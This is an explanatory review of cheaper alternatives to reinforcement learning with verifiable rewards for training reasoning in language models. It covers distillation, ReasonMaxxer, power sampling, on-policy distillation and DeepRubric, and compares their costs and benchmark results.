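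The ordinary students had learned from the same mathematics problems, so training on mathematics cannot by itself explain the losses. Ren and colleagues' results suggest two explanations. Weak students may gain little from long traces, and a single pass through the examples may not be enough. Boizard and colleagues made only one pass, so longer training might have reduced the losses, but it would have cost more.

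A student model gained most of the benefit of full reasoning distillation when 75% of its training examples were ordinary answers and the last 25% had reasoning traces. If traces are ten times as long as ordinary answers, this mixture contains about a third as many tokens as an all-reasoning set, and a half-and-half mixture contains just over half as many.

This order reduces the compute needed for training, but the student still writes long answers. Shuffling the two kinds of example together instead reduces the compute needed for answering. When reasoning data made up 25% to 50% of the shuffled set, students improved at mathematics and kept their answers short. Above 50%, they wrote long traces by default.

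### Why distillation does not settle the case of RLVR

Both groups of students learned from a model already trained to reason, since turning off its thinking mode did not undo that training. The study therefore compares two ways to use an existing reasoning model, and cannot show that a developer could have done as well if no one had trained such a model.

RLVR also tends to cause less forgetting than imitation, and its cost depends on the number of rollouts. A developer at the frontier may need RLVR because it has no stronger model to distill from. Boizard and colleagues suggest that their conclusions may still apply, since reinforcement learning usually costs more than distillation and does worse at the sizes they tested. They cite DeepSeek-AI's comparison, where a distilled model averaged 71.55 and one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. Mistral found a much smaller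 gap with a 24B model, 60.71 against 58.91. These results are reasons to prefer distillation to RLVR for small models, but they are little help in comparing RLVR with ordinary fine-tuning.

A strong teacher can also shorten a later reinforcement learning stage. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a model with about 3 billion active parameters reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad after only 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The training was this short partly because it built on extensive work by other developers. The model started as a capable reasoning model and was then trained on 338,000 traces by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much stronger model, before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeekMath-V2 graded its proofs during training. The gold-medal result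 also required the model to check and revise its proofs repeatedly at test time.

### Fifty problems and a small add-on

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonMaxxer, a method that needs no teacher model and trains on just 50 mathematics problems. The paper first compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same text, the two ranked different next tokens first at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely, and the differences occurred mostly where the base model's predictions were uncertain.

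The researchers then let the base model write, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Because both models always picked their most likely token, this necessarily reproduced the trained model's own answers, and so matched its accuracy exactly.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative version of this experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Where the two models agreed, the base model still picked its token partly at random. On 120 AIME problems, taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. A small number of choices therefore accounts for most of the gain, at least in this model. But the trained model had to supply those choices, so the experiment was not a cheaper way to get them.

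ReasonMaxxer tries to learn the choices from the base model's own attempts. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, and the method keeps 50 problems that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. It then marks the positions where the base model was most uncertain. Training makes the tokens at those positions more likely if the solution was right and less likely if it was wrong, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour everywhere else:

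$$\mathcal{L} = -\operatorname*{mean}_{t \in D}\big[A_i \log p_\theta(x_t)\big] + 0.2\,\operatorname*{mean}_{t \notin D}\big[\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of uncertain positions, $p_\theta(x_t)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to token $x_t$ given the preceding text, and $A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$, calculated much as in GRPO. Training changes only a set of added parameters equal to less than 1% of the model's size.

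The method resembles a single short round of RLVR in which the model generates all its rollouts in advance. It uses the model's own attempts, an automatic check and the advantage formula from GRPO, although the paper calls it free of reinforcement learning.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and the cost of each training run:

| Starting model | Before training | Versions trained by reinforcement learning | ReasonMaxxer |
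|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200); 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600); 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737); 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% ($4,600) | 47.6% ($4) |

The ReasonMaxxer costs come from the researchers' own runs and include generating the solutions and searching for a good uncertainty threshold. Some of the other costs are estimates, including the $103,000 figure, which the researchers inferred from published training settings. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, ReasonMaxxer would still be hundreds of times cheaper.

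The scores are a bigger problem than the costs. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 51.4% on MATH-500 in this study, but Zhang and colleagues measured what appears to be the same base model at 71% to 72%. ReasonMaxxer raised the score to 66.0%, still below what Zhang and colleagues found without training. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B also scored lower on this test than the 7B version, which suggests that the answer format or the prompt lowered its score. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to present answers in a format the grader accepts.

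The prompt may also have put competing models based on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at a disadvantage. These models had learned to reason at length, but their prompt included an instruction to give a concise solution.

Zhang and colleagues also recovered part of the gain without reinforcement learning. When they made the base model begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, its AIME accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Forcing it to write "Wait" at set points, to copy another of the trained model's habits, lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. They did not test a learned method like ReasonMaxxer.

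All six benchmarks in the ReasonMaxxer paper are in mathematics. Akgül and colleagues did not test programming, reworded problems or forgetting. Staying close to the base model may limit forgetting, but so far the only measured gains from this cheaper method are in mathematical accuracy.

### Sampling more carefully from the base model

It is also possible to leave the parameters alone and change how the model picks its answers. Karan and Du (2025) proposed such a method, called power sampling, in *Reasoning with Sampling*. It favours complete answers that the base model considers likely, by raising the probability $p$ of each answer to a power:

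$$p_\alpha(\text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer})^\alpha$$

They used $\alpha = 4$, but $\alpha = 2$ makes a simpler example. Suppose a model starts with step A 40% of the time and then always finishes in the same way. Otherwise it starts with step B and picks one of three endings, so each complete answer that starts with B has a probability of 20%. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and the three B answers a combined weight of 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its most likely next token, would square the probabilities of the first step instead. That gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B would become even more likely. Power sampling can therefore make a step that leads to one likely answer more probable than a step that leads to several less likely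 ones.

No one can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. After writing each block of 192 tokens, the algorithm picks a random earlier point, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the model considers both versions. It does this ten times per block. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

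| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science, and beat it in programming. But the low-temperature setting, which needs no extra computation, achieved about three-quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500. Some of the comparisons with GRPO also make power sampling look better than it is. The GRPO run on Phi-3.5-mini was a weak baseline, since it barely improved the mathematics score and lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

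The method needs no training but uses more computation for every answer. For a text of $T$ tokens, with blocks of $B$ tokens and $n$ rewrites per block, it generates about $nT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, where the average answer is 679 tokens, this ratio is 8.84. At the same settings, it would be about 130 for a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens.

The break-even rule for longer answers applies here too. Akgül and colleagues put the cost of one GRPO run on this base model at $600. If tokens cost $0.10 per million, the extra tokens that power sampling uses on problems like those in MATH500 would cost more than that run after about 1.1 million answers. Power sampling is therefore cheaper for someone with a few thousand questions, but a developer serving the public would soon save money by training.

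Later methods run faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports less than a tenth of the original method's delay. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 12.6 times from rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several candidates in parallel. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

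These methods may work for a simpler reason than the theory behind them suggests. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not get close to the intended distribution with a realistic amount of compute. A simple method that periodically kept only the most likely partial answers gave largely the same gains. When the researchers trained a model to match the distribution much more closely, the gains were inconsistent.

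Power sampling also falls well short of RLVR on harder problems. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found that it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR across three base models. Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature, so it included some of the improvement that Karan and Du had counted in the gain. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and for Qwen3-4B-Base the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

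Power sampling needs no teacher, and it cannot cause forgetting because it leaves the model unchanged. Karan and Du also measured performance outside mathematics, including on general chat requests, where it did better than GRPO on all three models. But these were standard benchmarks, so the results do not show whether the method makes a model more robust to altered questions.

### Correcting a student's own attempts

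On-policy distillation combines features of RLVR and imitation. The student writes its own attempt, as in RLVR, but a teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training reduces the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt and everything the student has written before position $t$. DeepSeek-AI used this method in DeepSeek-V4 to merge specialist models that it had first trained by reinforcement learning.

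Each step takes at least as much compute as a step of GRPO. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) explains that the teacher uses about as much compute as the reference copy in GRPO, or slightly more if it is larger than the student. The method can therefore save compute only if it needs fewer steps or shorter rollouts. It uses far more compute than SFT. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), merging specialists into Qwen3-8B took 383 GPU-hours in one experiment and 416 in another, while SFT took 26 and 18. The SFT figures exclude the compute needed to generate the teachers' answers, but a developer can reuse those answers in later runs.

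Training the teacher can take far more compute than the distillation. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) describes an agent experiment in a simulated science environment that took 1,217 GPU-hours, about 1,170 of them to train a teacher with GRPO. A modified method with existing teachers took 281 GPU-hours and raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.2%. The 281 GPU-hours don't include the compute other developers had used to train the existing teachers.

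*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that specialists from the same base model may be merged without further training. Its method runs each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers, then calculates the merged parameters layer by layer. This could almost eliminate the cost of merging, but the developer still has to train the specialists.

Much of the evidence about transfer from on-policy distillation is discouraging. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on different sets of mathematics problems, then used each as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. On two easier benchmarks, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On the harder AMC and AIME benchmarks, they averaged 8.6 points below the original model.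 The teachers had lost 11.4 points, so distillation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The way the researchers sorted the benchmarks exaggerates this contrast. They counted a benchmark as familiar only if all three teachers had kept at least 97% of the original model's score, so the other group was bound to include some losses. The comparison between students and teachers is more reliable, as is a separate experiment with artificial arithmetic problems. In that experiment, the student gained 93% to 96% as much as its teacher on problems of the length used in training, but only 76% to 86% as much on longer ones.

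Using the larger Qwen3-32B as teacher reduced the average loss on the harder benchmarks to 3.0 points, but the loss disappeared only when the researchers combined a stronger teacher with a broader set of training problems. Merging skills from different teachers did not always work well either. A student trained by one teacher for programming and another for long documents improved at both, but was no better than the original model at answering questions about long pieces of code.

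### Better rewards

A developer can also keep reinforcement learning but have the model learn more from each rollout. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEEPRUBRIC* for agents that search for sources and write long research reports. These reports have no single right answer that a program could check, so another language model grades them against a list of criteria. Developers usually write the question first and then have a model predict what a good report should contain, which can leave out important points or add criteria that no source supports.

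In DeepRubric, a language model breaks a broad topic into smaller questions and finds documents that answer each one. It then writes the research question and the grading criteria together from this material, so the agent is graded on things it was asked to find and can find. In a test on 750 reports, the original scored higher than a copy with planted factual errors 93.9% of the time under these criteria, compared with 86.8% under criteria written from the question and retrieved documents.

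Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with these rewards and compared it with DR Tulu, an earlier research agent of the same size:

| | DeepRubric | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on three research benchmarks | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| Rollouts | 71,680 | 486,400 |
| GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | 750 | 9,700 |
| Estimated total cost | about $1,700 | over $30,000 |

DeepRubric used about a thirteenth as many GPU-hours, mostly because it needed 6.8 times fewer rollouts. Each rollout also took about half as many GPU-hours, possibly because the hardware differed and DeepRubric searched a local document collection instead of the live web.

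The rewards alone account for a smaller difference in performance. When the researchers kept the questions and training fixed and changed only how they wrote the criteria, the average score after 75 steps was 67.1 with DeepRubric's criteria and 63.3 to 64.8 with criteria written from the question. The two systems also differed in their training questions and initial fine-tuning, so the better criteria may not explain the whole saving.

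DeepRubric still depends on strong models but uses them sparingly. DeepSeek-V3.2 built the evidence and the criteria, GPT-5.1 checked them and wrote 200 example research sessions, and a third model graded the reports during training. The paid model calls cost only $180. Replacing GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the checker left the average score almost unchanged, at 67.0, so checking does not seem to require the most expensive models.

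The trained agent also coped with a change of tools. During training it searched only a local collection of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, but the tests used live web search and questions from outside benchmarks. This is some evidence of robustness to new search conditions, although every test required the kind of research answer the agent was trained to write.
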